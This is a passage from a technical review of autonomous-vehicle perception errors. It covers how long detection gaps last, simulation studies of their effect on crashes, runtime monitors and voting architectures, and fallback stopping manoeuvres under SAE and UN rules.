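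The table compares three detectors that each run at ten frames a second and miss an object in 10% of frames. The last column counts gaps of 12 frames or more, which are too long for the pedestrian example. All counts are per hour with an object in view.

| Persistence (q) | Mean length of a gap | Gaps per hour | Gaps per hour of 12 frames or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.11 s | 3,240 | 0.00000003 |
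| 0.8 | 0.5 s | 720 | 62 |
| 0.95 | 2 s | 180 | 102 |

The detector with the fewest gaps is the most dangerous of the three, so choosing the one whose detections flicker least often would be a mistake.

The model assumes that a gap is equally likely to end in the next frame however long it has already lasted. This matters for safety because real detectors have several kinds of error at once, and the model can then underestimate how often long gaps occur. Suppose that 98 gaps out of 100 last one frame and the other two last 50 frames each. The mean is 1.98 frames, so an engineer who fits the model to these data gets a persistence of about 0.495. The fitted model then predicts that about one gap in 2,300 will last 12 frames or more, when in fact one in 50 does.

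### Which gaps a simulated car can tolerate

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used the two-state model to find out what kind of gap makes a driving system crash. They replaced the perception in Baidu's Apollo driving system with a perception error model. This model takes the simulator's list of true objects and their positions, removes or shifts some of the objects, and passes the altered list to Apollo's planner. The researchers can therefore control the errors exactly, without simulating camera images or laser pulses.

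In one scenario, the car approached a slower vehicle, which averaged 7, 10 or 15 m/s, and followed it to a red light. Piazzoni and colleagues varied the share of time Apollo could detect the slower vehicle from 0 to 100%. They also varied the average time before the detector switched between detecting and missing it, from a fraction of a second to 10 s. They ran each experiment at least 30 times.

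Detecting the other vehicle more often helped the car avoid collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the longest gap between detections had a much stronger effect. If the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even when it detected the vehicle only a small fraction of the time.

The 75% figure comes from one planner following one vehicle in a simulator, so it doesn't show how good a real detector has to be. The researchers also chose the errors by hand, so their result shows which errors Apollo's planner tolerated, but not how often a real perception system makes errors the planner can't tolerate.

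The result was different for a pedestrian crossing the road. Apollo detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost the track and treated the next detection as a new object. The more often this happened, the less safe the car became. As the chance of losing the track approached 50%, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict that their paths would cross, and did not brake. The Uber vehicle in Tempe failed in much the same way. A car can recognize a vehicle already in its path as a hazard without knowing how it got there, but it needs to know how someone approaching from the side has been moving to recognize the danger. An error in a single frame can therefore do lasting harm if it erases the object's history.

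Software can also lose this history when its computer is overloaded. In *ADPerf* (2025), a study of slow processing in driving systems, dropped frames left some obstacles undetected for more than a second, so the tracker treated them as gone. When they were detected again, they had no past positions, so their predicted paths were poor and the car replanned so often that it froze.

Piazzoni and colleagues also added random errors to the pedestrian's position, with a standard deviation of up to 12% of the distance and 1.5° of angle. These errors made little difference to safety, but each was independent of the last, and independent errors average out. A constant shift of the same size might have had a larger effect.

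### Fitting the errors to a real perception system

In a follow-up study, *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) replaced the hand-made errors with measured ones. They played the 20-second nuScenes recordings through Apollo's perception software and compared its output with the labelled objects. They divided the area around the car into cells 30° wide and 10 m deep, and grouped the objects in each cell by four levels of visibility. For each group, they counted how often a detected object stayed detected and how often a missed one stayed missed, which gives a and q directly. Where a group had few objects, they used information from neighbouring cells. They also fitted the average and spread of the position errors.

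They did this for a front camera alone, for lidar alone, and for camera, lidar and radar together, then ran each error model 500 times in each of three scenarios. They considered any approach within 1 m as serious as a collision.

| Scenario | Camera only | Lidar only | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both together | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

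The camera did poorly with the pedestrian mainly because it placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that Apollo did not predict the collision. It detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar did. When there was also a slower vehicle in front, the car drove more cautiously and had more room for error.

This is a much better basis for simulation than guesswork, but errors in the fitted model are still more independent than real ones. The labels are half a second apart, so the data cannot show how long a shorter gap lasted. Errors are drawn separately for each object, so the model does not simulate low sun hiding every object in view at once. It also leaves out weather and ghost detections.

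### From misses to a crash rate

Oboril and colleagues, whose definition of a safety-relevant error appeared earlier, tried to calculate how often perception errors would make a vehicle crash. Their model multiplies three inputs for each range of speeds and adds up the results:

crash rate = sum of (share of time at that speed × share of that time in a dangerous situation × severe misses per hour)

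The first two inputs came from the drone recordings of German motorways. For example, cars spent 64% of their time at 100 to 130 km/h, and for 17.6% of that time they were behind a vehicle that was braking or was less than five seconds from a collision. Over all speeds, the dangerous share comes to the roughly 20% mentioned earlier.

German motorways have about one accident with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours of driving. To do no worse, a perception system could make at most one severe miss in about 26,000 hours. To achieve a mean time of a million hours between severe accidents, it could make at most one in about 200,000 hours.

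Oboril and colleagues then measured a real detector, but it was a research model that used only lidar and found about 90% of objects. No public motorway dataset was large enough, so they used 1.4 hours of recordings from Lyft. They assumed the worst case, in which every missed vehicle was stationary and the car was travelling at the speed limit. The detector made three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in all.

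The model treats every frame as a new situation, so it counts the three misses as 17 errors, or about 12 an hour, and predicts a severe crash every 25 minutes. If it counted each miss once, it would predict one every 2.3 hours. If the same recordings had ten frames a second instead of five, the predicted crash rate would double, because the three misses would fill 34 frames.

Neither way of counting is right, because a flicker that the tracker bridges should not count, and a two-second gap should count once if it comes at a dangerous moment. The limit of one severe miss in 26,000 hours means little until somebody decides how to count a long miss. Oboril and colleagues acknowledged the problem and planned to add duration to the model.

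### Equal amounts of error, spread differently

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* reports a larger simulation, with 18,356 runs. The paper uses "hallucination" to mean any false picture of the road that perception passes to the controller, including one with something missing. A self-driving car had to cross a junction without traffic lights by finding a gap between five vehicles that had right of way and drove at up to 54 km/h. The researchers altered the information that reached the controller in 9,661 runs. The other runs had only ordinary sensor noise, and the car crashed in roughly 1% of them.

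| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injected error |
|---|---|
| One vehicle missing | 5.2 times |
| Everything within a blind region missing | 4.9 times |
| Vehicles shifted by an angle | 2.5 times |
| Ghost vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Information delayed | 1.8 times |
| Vehicles at the wrong distance | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

Misses were the most dangerous errors on average, as in Oboril and colleagues' motorway analysis, but the effects of individual errors varied widely. A delay of 0.29 s, in which a vehicle at 54 km/h moves about 4 m, did not significantly change the odds of a collision, while a delay of 0.58 s, or about 9 m, tripled them. Shifting the vehicles by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, but the same shift to the left had no significant effect. Hiding or inventing the third vehicle made a collision less likely. These details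 probably depend on the layout of the one junction in the study.

The same total amount of error was more dangerous when it was concentrated in unbroken stretches. For "intermittent" errors, the software decided at random in every 14.5-millisecond cycle whether to apply the error. For "permanent" errors, it decided once, at the start, whether to apply the error for the whole run. Both kinds used the same probabilities, from 1% to 50%, so on average they were present for the same share of the time, about 18%. Intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.3 and permanent ones by 3.9.

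The figure of 3.9 understates how dangerous a permanent error is. About 82% of the "permanent" runs contained no injected error, because a single random draw at the start of each run decided whether to inject one. If those runs crashed at the ordinary rate of about 1%, the runs with an error must have crashed roughly 15% to 20% of the time.

The intermittent errors were also more harmful than one might expect, given that each lasted only a few hundredths of a second. The study used a deliberately simple controller, apparently without a tracker to bridge gaps. The researchers also measured how close the car came to other vehicles, but that distance shrank about as much with a 1% chance of error as with a 25% chance. Something other than the injected errors may have affected that distance, so the collision figures are better evidence.

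### How long real errors last

There are few direct measurements of how long perception errors last. No company seems to have published the distribution of gap lengths from a commercial fleet, and most academic benchmarks report only scores that ignore frame order. The best public substitute comes from the nuScenes tracking competitions, which record the longest gap in each object's track.

In the 2019 competition described in *nuScenes* (2019), the longest gap averaged between 1.4 s and 5.9 s, depending on the tracker. *PolarMOT* (2022) listed five newer trackers with averages between 0.66 s and 0.80 s. These gaps remain after tracking, so they are closer to what a planner would receive than a detector's raw misses are. A car at 15 m/s covers about 10 m in 0.66 s.

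Independent misses could produce an average gap of 0.66 s, because labels are half a second apart and the gap is little more than one missed label. The same results contain better evidence that errors persist. The tracker in *PolarMOT* followed 5,701 objects for at least 80% of the time they were present, but another 1,686 for at most 20%. Independent misses would not divide objects in this way. A tracker with a 75% chance of following any object in any frame would follow an object for four frames or fewer out of 20 less than once in a million times. Some objects are evidently hard to track for as long as they are in view. Many of them are probably distant or largely hidden, and the published counts do not show how many were in the car's way.

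The other measurements cover only a few cases. The three severe misses that Oboril and colleagues found lasted 1.1 s on average, the same as the time the car had to spare in the pedestrian example. Kaul and colleagues describe a detector that missed a vehicle directly ahead in the car's lane for 38 labelled frames in a row, or 19 s. Braking at the last moment to avoid a collision would have required a deceleration of 10 m/s², the highest value their measure allows, though a gentle lane change would also have worked.

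The same recording shows why duration matters for ghosts. One ghost lasted 24 frames and would have caused mild braking of about 1.5 m/s². Two others would have caused braking of around 6 m/s² but lasted only three frames each. The longer ghost would have reduced the car's speed by 17.5 m/s, and the shorter ones by about 9 m/s each.

*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tested software that warns of a work zone ahead, rather than software that detects single objects. The warnings came too early or too late by a median of 1.3 s and a mean of 2.7 s. The mean is about twice the median because a few errors were very long, a pattern that a single two-state model handles badly. Some of the error comes from the labels, since people disagree about where a work zone begins.

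### Fooling a detector without fooling the car

Security researchers cause misses deliberately by altering objects so that detectors overlook them. For years they reported only how often the detector failed. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked whether these failures would also make the car behave incorrectly.

They filmed altered stop signs from a range of distances and measured how often four detectors missed them. Then they reproduced those miss rates in a simulator with a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's planner and a standard controller. The most effective alteration made its detector miss the sign 71% of the time on average, yet the simulated car never drove past the stop line in tests at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

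Most of the misses happened far from the sign, where they have no effect, but the average miss rate doesn't show this. One alteration caused a detector to miss the sign 53% of the time overall, yet it still found the sign in 90.4% of frames taken from 15 to 20 m away. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

This is good evidence that a high miss rate need not affect the vehicle, but weaker evidence that misses are brief. In the simulator, Wang and colleagues dropped each detection at random with the measured probability, so a miss in one frame did not make a miss in the next more likely. With a miss rate of 9.6%, the chance of missing the sign in three particular frames in a row is about 1 in 1,100. If whatever hid the sign in one frame also hid it in the next two, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Each test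 had ten runs per speed, too few to rule out an occasional failure.

The study also showed that the protection depends on where the missed detections occur. Alterations designed with the whole vehicle in mind, including its stopping distance, raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points.

Cars on sale have a similar but longer-lasting protection. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly remember a sign until the car has passed it, so an attack can hide a sign only by preventing every detection. The same memory presumably makes brief false detections worse, because a speed limit sign detected in error for a moment can stay in force until the car passes its apparent location.

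Much shorter gaps in detection can cause a collision when the missed object is a vehicle ahead. In the motorway simulations mentioned earlier, where losing the vehicle in front for more than 0.4 s led to collisions, the car began braking 0.6 s late on average. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* also reports that collisions were less frequent in stop-and-go traffic, but that the car came within 1 m of the vehicle ahead in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% when perception worked normally. Unlike a stop sign, which stays where the software remembers it, a vehicle can brake during the gap and no longer be where the tracker predicts.

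### Which errors end and which persist

The clearest transient errors are borderline detections, in which the detector's confidence hovers around the threshold for reporting an object. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, calls the result "detector flicker" and lists its causes as partial occlusion, changing light, motion blur and changes in apparent size. Ramanagopal and colleagues found that detectors often report an object in one image of a stereo pair and miss it in the other, although the images are nearly identical. If such a small change of view can reverse the outcome, the car's movement will usually reverse it again within a few frames.

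Distance causes flicker only within a limited range. The weakest of the four detectors that Wang and colleagues tested detected no unaltered stop signs beyond 20 m, 31% between 15 and 20 m, 71% between 10 and 15 m, and all of them within 10 m. A car approaching at 30 mph would have one long gap in detection, then less than a second of flicker, then reliable detection. The long gap ends only because the car gets closer to the sign, which leaves less distance for braking.

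Random position errors also tend to be brief. *The missing link* (2021), a proposal for arguing that perception is safe, treats position errors caused by falling rain as independent from one moment to the next, because the drops keep changing. Errors caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface recur in every frame, because the surface stays the same. This distinction is based on reasoning about causes rather than on measurements of how long the errors last, and it covers rain in the air but not a drop that settles on a lens.

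The same reasoning applies to the causes that worry safety engineers most. A car driving west at sunset faces the glare until the road turns. A child behind a parked van stays hidden until the child or the van moves. A detector that has never seen an overturned lorry will probably not recognise it any better in the next frame, and a twisted sensor bracket shifts every object until a mechanic repairs it. Few measurements exist of how long these errors last, but the objects that trackers lost for most of their time in view, and the 19-second miss of a vehicle directly ahead, are much more consistent with lasting causes like these than with random flicker.

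Occlusion can cause brief or long perception errors. A passing cyclist may hide a pedestrian for two frames, while a parked bus may hide one for half a minute. Engineers therefore have to estimate how long errors from each cause last in the places where the car will drive.

Filtering also changes the mix of errors that reaches the planner. In the earlier example with 98 gaps of one frame and two of 50 frames, a tracker that bridges five frames removes the 98 short gaps and leaves the two long ones. The number of gaps falls by a factor of 50, but about half of the missed frames remain, all in gaps that last five seconds.

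## Monitors that check the main system, and the blind spots they share

When a perception error lasts too long for the tracker to filter out, the planner may choose an unsafe path. Engineers add a monitor to detect that path before the car follows it.

### How a path gets checked

The check runs continuously, typically five to twenty times a second, in four steps:

1. The main system proposes a path, a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds.
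2. The monitor tests this path against its own picture of the world and accepts or rejects it.
3. A fallback planner prepares another path that ends in a stop.
4. A decision unit sends the main system's path to the steering and brakes if the monitor has accepted it, and the fallback's path if not.

Engineers call this arrangement doer/checker/fallback. It is appealing because checking a path is easier than finding one. A monitor only needs to work out whether the car would hit something, not which lane leads to the airport or whether the shape ahead is a van or a lorry. It can therefore run on a slower computer that meets stricter safety standards.

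The main alternative is three-channel voting. The subsystems that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017 vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Complete driving channels have to vote on paths, and two channels that are working correctly may choose different ones, for example if one passes a parked van and the other waits behind it. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a voter that accepts any two channels whose paths are similar. If no two agree, the car carries out a stop stored in advance. If two channels have stopped sending output, the third drives the car unchecked.

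Voting works well against random faults, because two broken channels rarely propose the same wrong path. But if two channels miss the same pedestrian, both will propose continuing down the lane, and the voter will count that as a majority. A monitor that also misses the pedestrian will accept the path too.

### The monitor's miss rate when the main system has failed

In the monitored design, harm requires an unsafe path and a monitor that accepts it:

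P(harm) = P(unsafe path) × P(monitor accepts it, given that it is unsafe)

This formula does not include the monitor's overall miss rate. Suppose a car meets 100,000 hazards, of which the main system misses 100 and the monitor misses 1,000, or 1%. Under the product rule, both would miss the same hazard only once. But if the monitor misses 30% of the hazards that the main system misses, both will miss 30. The monitor's miss rate on the other 99,900 hazards is still only 0.97%, so testing it on hazards that the main system detects would not reveal the problem.

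Real sensors show a milder version of this. In Cao and colleagues' recordings, the lidar detector's miss rate within 10 m nearly doubled for objects that the camera detector had missed.

To measure the conditional rate, engineers have to test the monitor on the main system's failures. With a hundred failures, they could estimate a rate of 30% to within about 9 percentage points. But a main system that fails once in 10,000 hours would take about a million hours to produce that many. Failures of earlier versions are easier to collect, but engineers have usually fixed those, and the ones that remain may be harder for the monitor to detect too.

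### Why a safe-distance rule cannot catch a missing object

Many monitors check distances. One is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced in the same 2017 paper as their vote. It calculates the smallest safe gap to each road user from both parties' speeds and how hard each can brake. If the planned path would leave a smaller gap, the car has to respond, usually by braking.

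In the earlier example, a car at 15 m/s needed 23.25 m to stop, including the distance it travelled during the system's delay. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 20 m ahead. If the main system's object list correctly places the pedestrian at 20 m, the rule rejects any path that continues at full speed. If the list wrongly places the pedestrian at 25 m, the rule still allows the car to continue for the moment. If the pedestrian isn't on the list, the rule has no gap to calculate and accepts the path.

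Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, reviewed published monitor designs and concluded that all those using the main system's perception output can catch planning mistakes but not perception mistakes. A mathematical proof that a path is safe doesn't help, because it covers only the objects in that output.

### Checking the object list against raw lidar

One remedy is to give the monitor a simpler picture built directly from sensor data, such as an occupancy grid. The grid divides the ground around the car into cells, for example 0.5 m across, and stores the probability that each one contains an obstacle. Lidar returns from above the road surface raise the probability for their cell. The monitor compares the grid with the main system's object list. An occupied cell that no listed object covers suggests that the main system missed an obstacle, and a listed object with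 no occupied cells under it suggests a false detection.

Buerkle and colleagues combined such a grid with plausibility checks, which test whether each object's movement since the last frame is physically possible. They injected errors into a simulator's true list of objects and counted how many the monitor detected. With 0.5 m cells, the grid reliably detected objects placed at least 0.7 m too far away, and with 0.2 m cells it detected errors of 0.4 m. It was less reliable for objects placed too close, which is a less dangerous error.

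The plausibility checks caught over 95% of position errors larger than 0.4 m when the errors came and went at random. Like a tracking filter, they could not catch constant position errors, and only the grid helps with those. They caught brief speed errors above 2 m/s but lasting ones only above 6 m/s, which is too coarse to tell a standing pedestrian from a moving one.

In *Safe Perception*, Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022) then tested a grid monitor on real recordings from Lyft. At its core, a fixed rule counts points as obstacles if they are well above the road but low enough for the car to hit. Two neural networks judge the ambiguous points, but neither can delete a point that the rule has clearly marked as an obstacle. The main system was PointPillars, a lidar detector that reports an object when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The test covered 3,046 labelled objects on the road,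 within 36 m ahead and 8.5 m to the side.

| Configuration | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, threshold 0.1 | 18 | 224 |
| Detector alone, threshold 0.3 | 34 | 45 |
| Detector alone, threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| Monitor alone, sensitive height rule | 4 | 539 |
| Monitor alone, strict height rule | 15 | 41 |
| Monitor alone, strict rule with neural networks | 4 | 59 |
| Detector (0.3) with full monitor | 4 | 85 |
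| Detector (0.5) with full monitor | 4 | 62 |

The monitor removed most of the misses. Some had been serious, including a clearly visible cyclist and, when the threshold rose by 0.1, a whole truck directly ahead.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the two systems' blind spots overlap. The monitor missed 4 of 3,046 objects, or 0.13%. The detector at threshold 0.3 missed 34, probably including the same four, because both systems mainly missed objects hidden behind others. If so, the monitor missed 12% of the objects that the detector missed, about 90 times its overall rate. The overlap was harmless here because the monitor detected another car in front of each vehicle it missed.

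The detector and the monitor both depend on the lidar, so a lidar failure can affect both. The design assumes that the lidar returns points from every visible object. Buerkle and colleagues checked this assumption against the Lyft labels and found more than two points on over 99.8% of relevant objects, but that result only applies to the conditions in which Lyft recorded. They recommend adding other types of sensor in a finished vehicle.

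### A monitor with a guaranteed range

Instead of estimating a miss rate, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, specify what their monitor is certain to detect. It groups lidar points by their geometry, without machine learning. For the lidar in their simulator, it always detects an obstacle of height y metres at distance x metres if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

The back of a saloon car, at 0.75 m high, therefore has a guaranteed detection range of 21 m. With their settings (braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s), an approaching car can stop within that distance from at most about 64 km/h. With the more cautious values used earlier, 6 m/s² and 0.3 s, the maximum speed is about 51 km/h.

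The monitor brakes if it detects an obstacle on a collision course that the main system has missed. The detection guarantee doesn't depend on why the main system missed the obstacle, so the monitor's miss rate in these cases is zero as long as three conditions hold. The obstacle must be too wide to fit between neighbouring lidar beams, and each beam must return from the first thing it hits. The obstacle must also be beyond the closest few metres, which other sensors must cover.

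Fog violates the last condition. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that cuts the speed limit to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog, which would limit the 64 km/h car to about 6 km/h. The lower limit would keep fog from causing a shared miss only if the car measures visibility correctly, a problem they leave to other research.

### Disagreement between channels and unfamiliar scenes

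A monitor can also compare two perception channels and react when they differ. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) installed such a monitor in a Volkswagen ID.3 to compare a camera detector with a lidar detector. It compares detected objects only inside a zone calculated from the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance, so a disagreement about a distant parked car doesn't stop the vehicle. In a car park, they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera detector labelled it a truck, the lidar detector reported no vehicle, and the ID.3 made an emergency stop.

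If both detectors had missed the box, there would have been no disagreement to detect. A separate anomaly monitor can help here because it estimates whether a camera image resembles the training data. It flagged a person lying in the road, a posture missing from that data, and triggered a stop. After the detector was retrained on the recording, it recognised the person and the alarm no longer sounded.

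An anomaly monitor can in principle catch a training gap that every channel shares. But this one is a neural network that uses a camera, so glare could affect both it and the detector. The evidence is also limited. Aslam and colleagues staged a few scenes, tested each monitor separately and did not count false alarms. They had not yet tested the planned switch to a simpler perception system.

### The Safety Shell comparison

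The Safety Shell replaces the single main system with several complete driving channels, each with its own picture of the world and its own planner. It tests every channel's path against every channel's picture. For each path, it calculates the last moment at which emergency braking would still avoid the danger. If that moment is far enough away, it gives the current channel time to correct itself before switching to another.

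In one simulated run, channel 1 placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while channel 2 placed the pedestrian at the edge and about to cross. Emergency braking would not be needed for another 1.6 s. The settings allowed a switch to channel 2 only when 1.5 s or less remained, so the Safety Shell kept channel 1 for one more step of 0.1 s. Channel 1's error persisted, and channel 2 took over without an emergency stop. The Safety Shell thus filters over time, but how long it waits depends on the time left before emergency braking is needed, not on a fixed number of frames.

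Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with simpler designs in simulations at 29 to 90 km/h. A basic monitor uses one extra picture of the world and makes an emergency stop if it finds a danger. A "fused" design lets the main planner use only space that both pictures show as free. An RSS design has two extra pictures and restricts the car's movement if any of the three shows too small a gap. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision and the average peak braking in response to a ghost pedestrian that only the second channel reported.

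| Design | Object missed by first channel | Object missed by first two channels | Unsafe path from first two planners | Braking for ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not affected |
| Basic monitor | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8 m/s² |
| Fused picture | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.6 m/s² |
| RSS, three pictures | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.2 m/s² |
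| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2 m/s² |

The results are all 0% or 100% because the researchers decided which channels would fail. In the shared-miss tests, they left the third channel unaffected, so the test design guaranteed its success. The comparison does show that a better way of choosing between channels cannot make up for a hazard that all of them miss. Hanselaar and colleagues note that they know of no method for measuring how different channels are or how much their unknown weaknesses overlap.

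The Safety Shell's advantage comes after the monitor finds a danger. When only the first channel missed an object, the basic monitor completed none of its runs, RSS completed half, and both versions of the Safety Shell completed all of them.

### How unwanted braking limits sensitivity

In the Lyft results, the sensitive height rule missed fewer objects than the strict one but raised 13 times as many false alarms. Adding the neural networks to the strict rule reduced misses just as much with few extra alarms, so more information can ease the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Some of the remaining alarms came from overhanging branches, roadside plants and spray behind another car.

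Even a tiny false-alarm rate is a problem because the monitor is so rarely needed. Suppose the main system misses a relevant hazard once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor checks ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. If one frame in a million causes a false alarm, the car makes an unnecessary emergency stop every 28 hours, or about 360 for each hazard the main system misses. The Lyft monitor's false-alarm rate was far higher, at about one for every 50 real objects, although many of its alarms would not have been in the car's path.

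A designer can require the alarm to persist for several frames before the car brakes, but this has the same drawbacks as strict confirmation in a tracker. For example, a branch above the road triggers the monitor in every frame, so the car would still brake for it.

A gentler response also makes a sensitive monitor more tolerable. In the fused design, the planner treats a ghost object as real and steers or slows to avoid it. This keeps the braking in the table light, but it also makes the car more hesitant.

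### What Drago and colleagues modelled

Drago and colleagues compared four ways of combining these parts in a driverless motorway system:

- **Three-channel voting** works as described earlier, with two identical voters.
- **The channel-wise design** has a main system, a fallback and one monitor that checks both of them.
- **The layer-wise design** gives the main system and the fallback a separate monitor each.
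- **AD-EYE** has a main channel and a supervisor that sets limits on what that channel may do. If the main channel exceeds them, a fallback takes over, but nothing checks the fallback's path.

Each model starts with every component working and ends in a safe stop or an unsafe state. Components fail at constant rates, without repair. Complex components, such as planners and monitors, fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour (once in 100,000 hours), and simple ones, such as voters, at 10⁻⁶ per hour. A failed complex component either stops producing outputs or produces wrong ones. If no channel can be trusted, the car attempts its stored stopping maneuver, which may fail.

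| Parameter | Baseline | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Share of complex failures that affect one component alone | 87.5% | 80% to 95% |
| Chance that a failed component gives wrong outputs | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| Chance that the stored stop succeeds | 85% | 75% to 95% |
| Disagreements between healthy voting channels, per hour | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ | Same |

The low end of the first range is 80% in the paper's list of parameters but 85% in its text. The results are most useful as rankings:

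| Design | Safety over 35,000 hours | Mean operating time | Chance of eventually ending in a safe stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | Highest | Medium | Low |
| Channel-wise | Second | Short | Second highest |
| AD-EYE | Lower | Short | Highest |
| Voting, rare disagreement | Close to channel-wise, then lower | Longest | Low |
| Voting, frequent disagreement | Lowest | Shortest | Medium |

The layer-wise design ranks first for safety over 35,000 hours but does badly in the long run, because it can keep driving after its fallback layer has failed, and failures then accumulate until one is dangerous. The channel-wise design stops at the first failure of any complex component. The 35,000-hour result seems more relevant to a real car, because it covers almost ten years of driving ten hours a day, and a mechanic would normally repair a failed fallback long before then.

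Voting performs poorly when channels disagree often, even if nothing is broken. At a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, healthy channels disagree once every 10,000 hours on average. Each time, the car relies on a stored stop, which fails in 15% of cases. Over 10,000 hours, disagreement alone would therefore put roughly one car in seven in the unsafe state.

### Why the common-cause share made little difference

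Changing the share of common-cause failures barely affected how often each design ended safely. It mainly affected the mean operating time, which rose as the share increased because several components failed in one event instead of in several separate events.

Shared perception errors could still be harmful despite this result. In a three-component design, the stated rates make common-cause events only about 2% to 8% of all complex-component failure events. Each failed component has an independent 30% chance of giving wrong outputs, so when two fail together, both give wrong outputs in only 9% of cases. Even then, the unsafe path gets through only if the monitor's mistake is to accept it. By contrast, when two channels miss the same pedestrian in fog, both are always wrong in the same way.

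The model also describes components that break and stay broken. Hanselaar and colleagues cite an analysis of supervised test drives in which such faults caused 14% of the interruptions to automated driving. Another 69% came from systems that worked as designed but could not handle the situation. Failure to detect a pedestrian usually belongs in this larger group.

The likelihood of wrong outputs affected the long-run results more. As it rose, the layer-wise design ended unsafely more often, and voting slightly more often. AD-EYE's mean operating time increased, but part of that increase is not an improvement, because nothing checks the fallback and the car can keep driving after the fallback has failed.

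The stored stop's success rate did not affect operating time, but it directly changed the share of safe endings. It mattered most for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design, which rely on the stored stop more than the others do. A company that chooses a design because it stops early therefore needs strong evidence that the stop works.

Drago and colleagues present these results as comparisons, not predictions. They based the parameters on preliminary estimates agreed with an industry working group, gave similar components the same failure rate in every design, and left out delays in detecting faults. They did not check the model against data from real vehicles.

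### Safety layers around learned drivers

The same arrangement can supervise a system that learned to drive by imitation. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network trained on 300 hours of human driving to propose a path, then applies fixed rules to check it for collisions, traffic violations and movements the car can't make. If the path fails, the system chooses the most similar path that passes. In simulation, the checks cut collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per thousand miles, and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. On more than 150 miles of San Francisco streets, with safety drivers on board, the rules were in control 7.9% of the time.

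The 95% figure concerns planning mistakes, such as cutting a corner or misjudging the length of a bus. The rules used the same perception output as the network, and the simulator built its traffic from recordings of that output. If perception had missed a pedestrian during the original drive, the simulation left them out, and the car could drive through that spot without registering a collision.

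Waymo's onboard validation layer similarly checks the paths that the company's learned model generates. How well it protects against missed objects depends on where its perception data comes from. If the data comes from the same sensor fusion encoder that feeds the path generator, the layer will miss any pedestrian the encoder misses. A separate lidar grid would give it a chance to detect that pedestrian.

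A pure end-to-end network has no object list, so a monitor needs another way to get information about surrounding objects. A developer could train the network to output a list of objects as well as a path, but an object that the network never learned to recognise could be missing from the list and ignored in the path. Building a separate perception system costs more, but the monitor would then not miss an object merely because the driving network left it off a shared list.

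## Fallback manoeuvres, and when stopping is not available or not safe

A monitor can reject an unsafe path, but the car then needs a safer alternative, which is usually to stop. Stopping can also be dangerous, depending on where the car is, what it can still perceive and, in a large fleet, how many other cars stop at the same time.

### What the SAE and UN texts require

J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, defines fallback as the response when a failure affects the driving or the car leaves its operational design domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition calls this a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At SAE's Level 3, the system can rely on a person in the driver's seat to respond. At Level 4,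 which includes driverless robotaxis, the system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

UN Regulation 157 sets numerical requirements for Level 3 systems that drive on motorways. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. When such a system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, which is a warning to the driver to take over. The warning must intensify within 4 s. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally at least 10 s after the warning started. It switches on its hazard lights and aims to slow at no more than 4 m/s², although it may brake harder for very short periods. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once and brake harder.

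At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m during the 10 s wait and another 163 m while braking. The system therefore has to keep driving for 19 s and more than half a kilometre after finding that it cannot continue. This delay is reasonable when the motorway is about to end, but it is too long for a missed pedestrian 40 m ahead, when the car in the earlier example had only about a second to spare.

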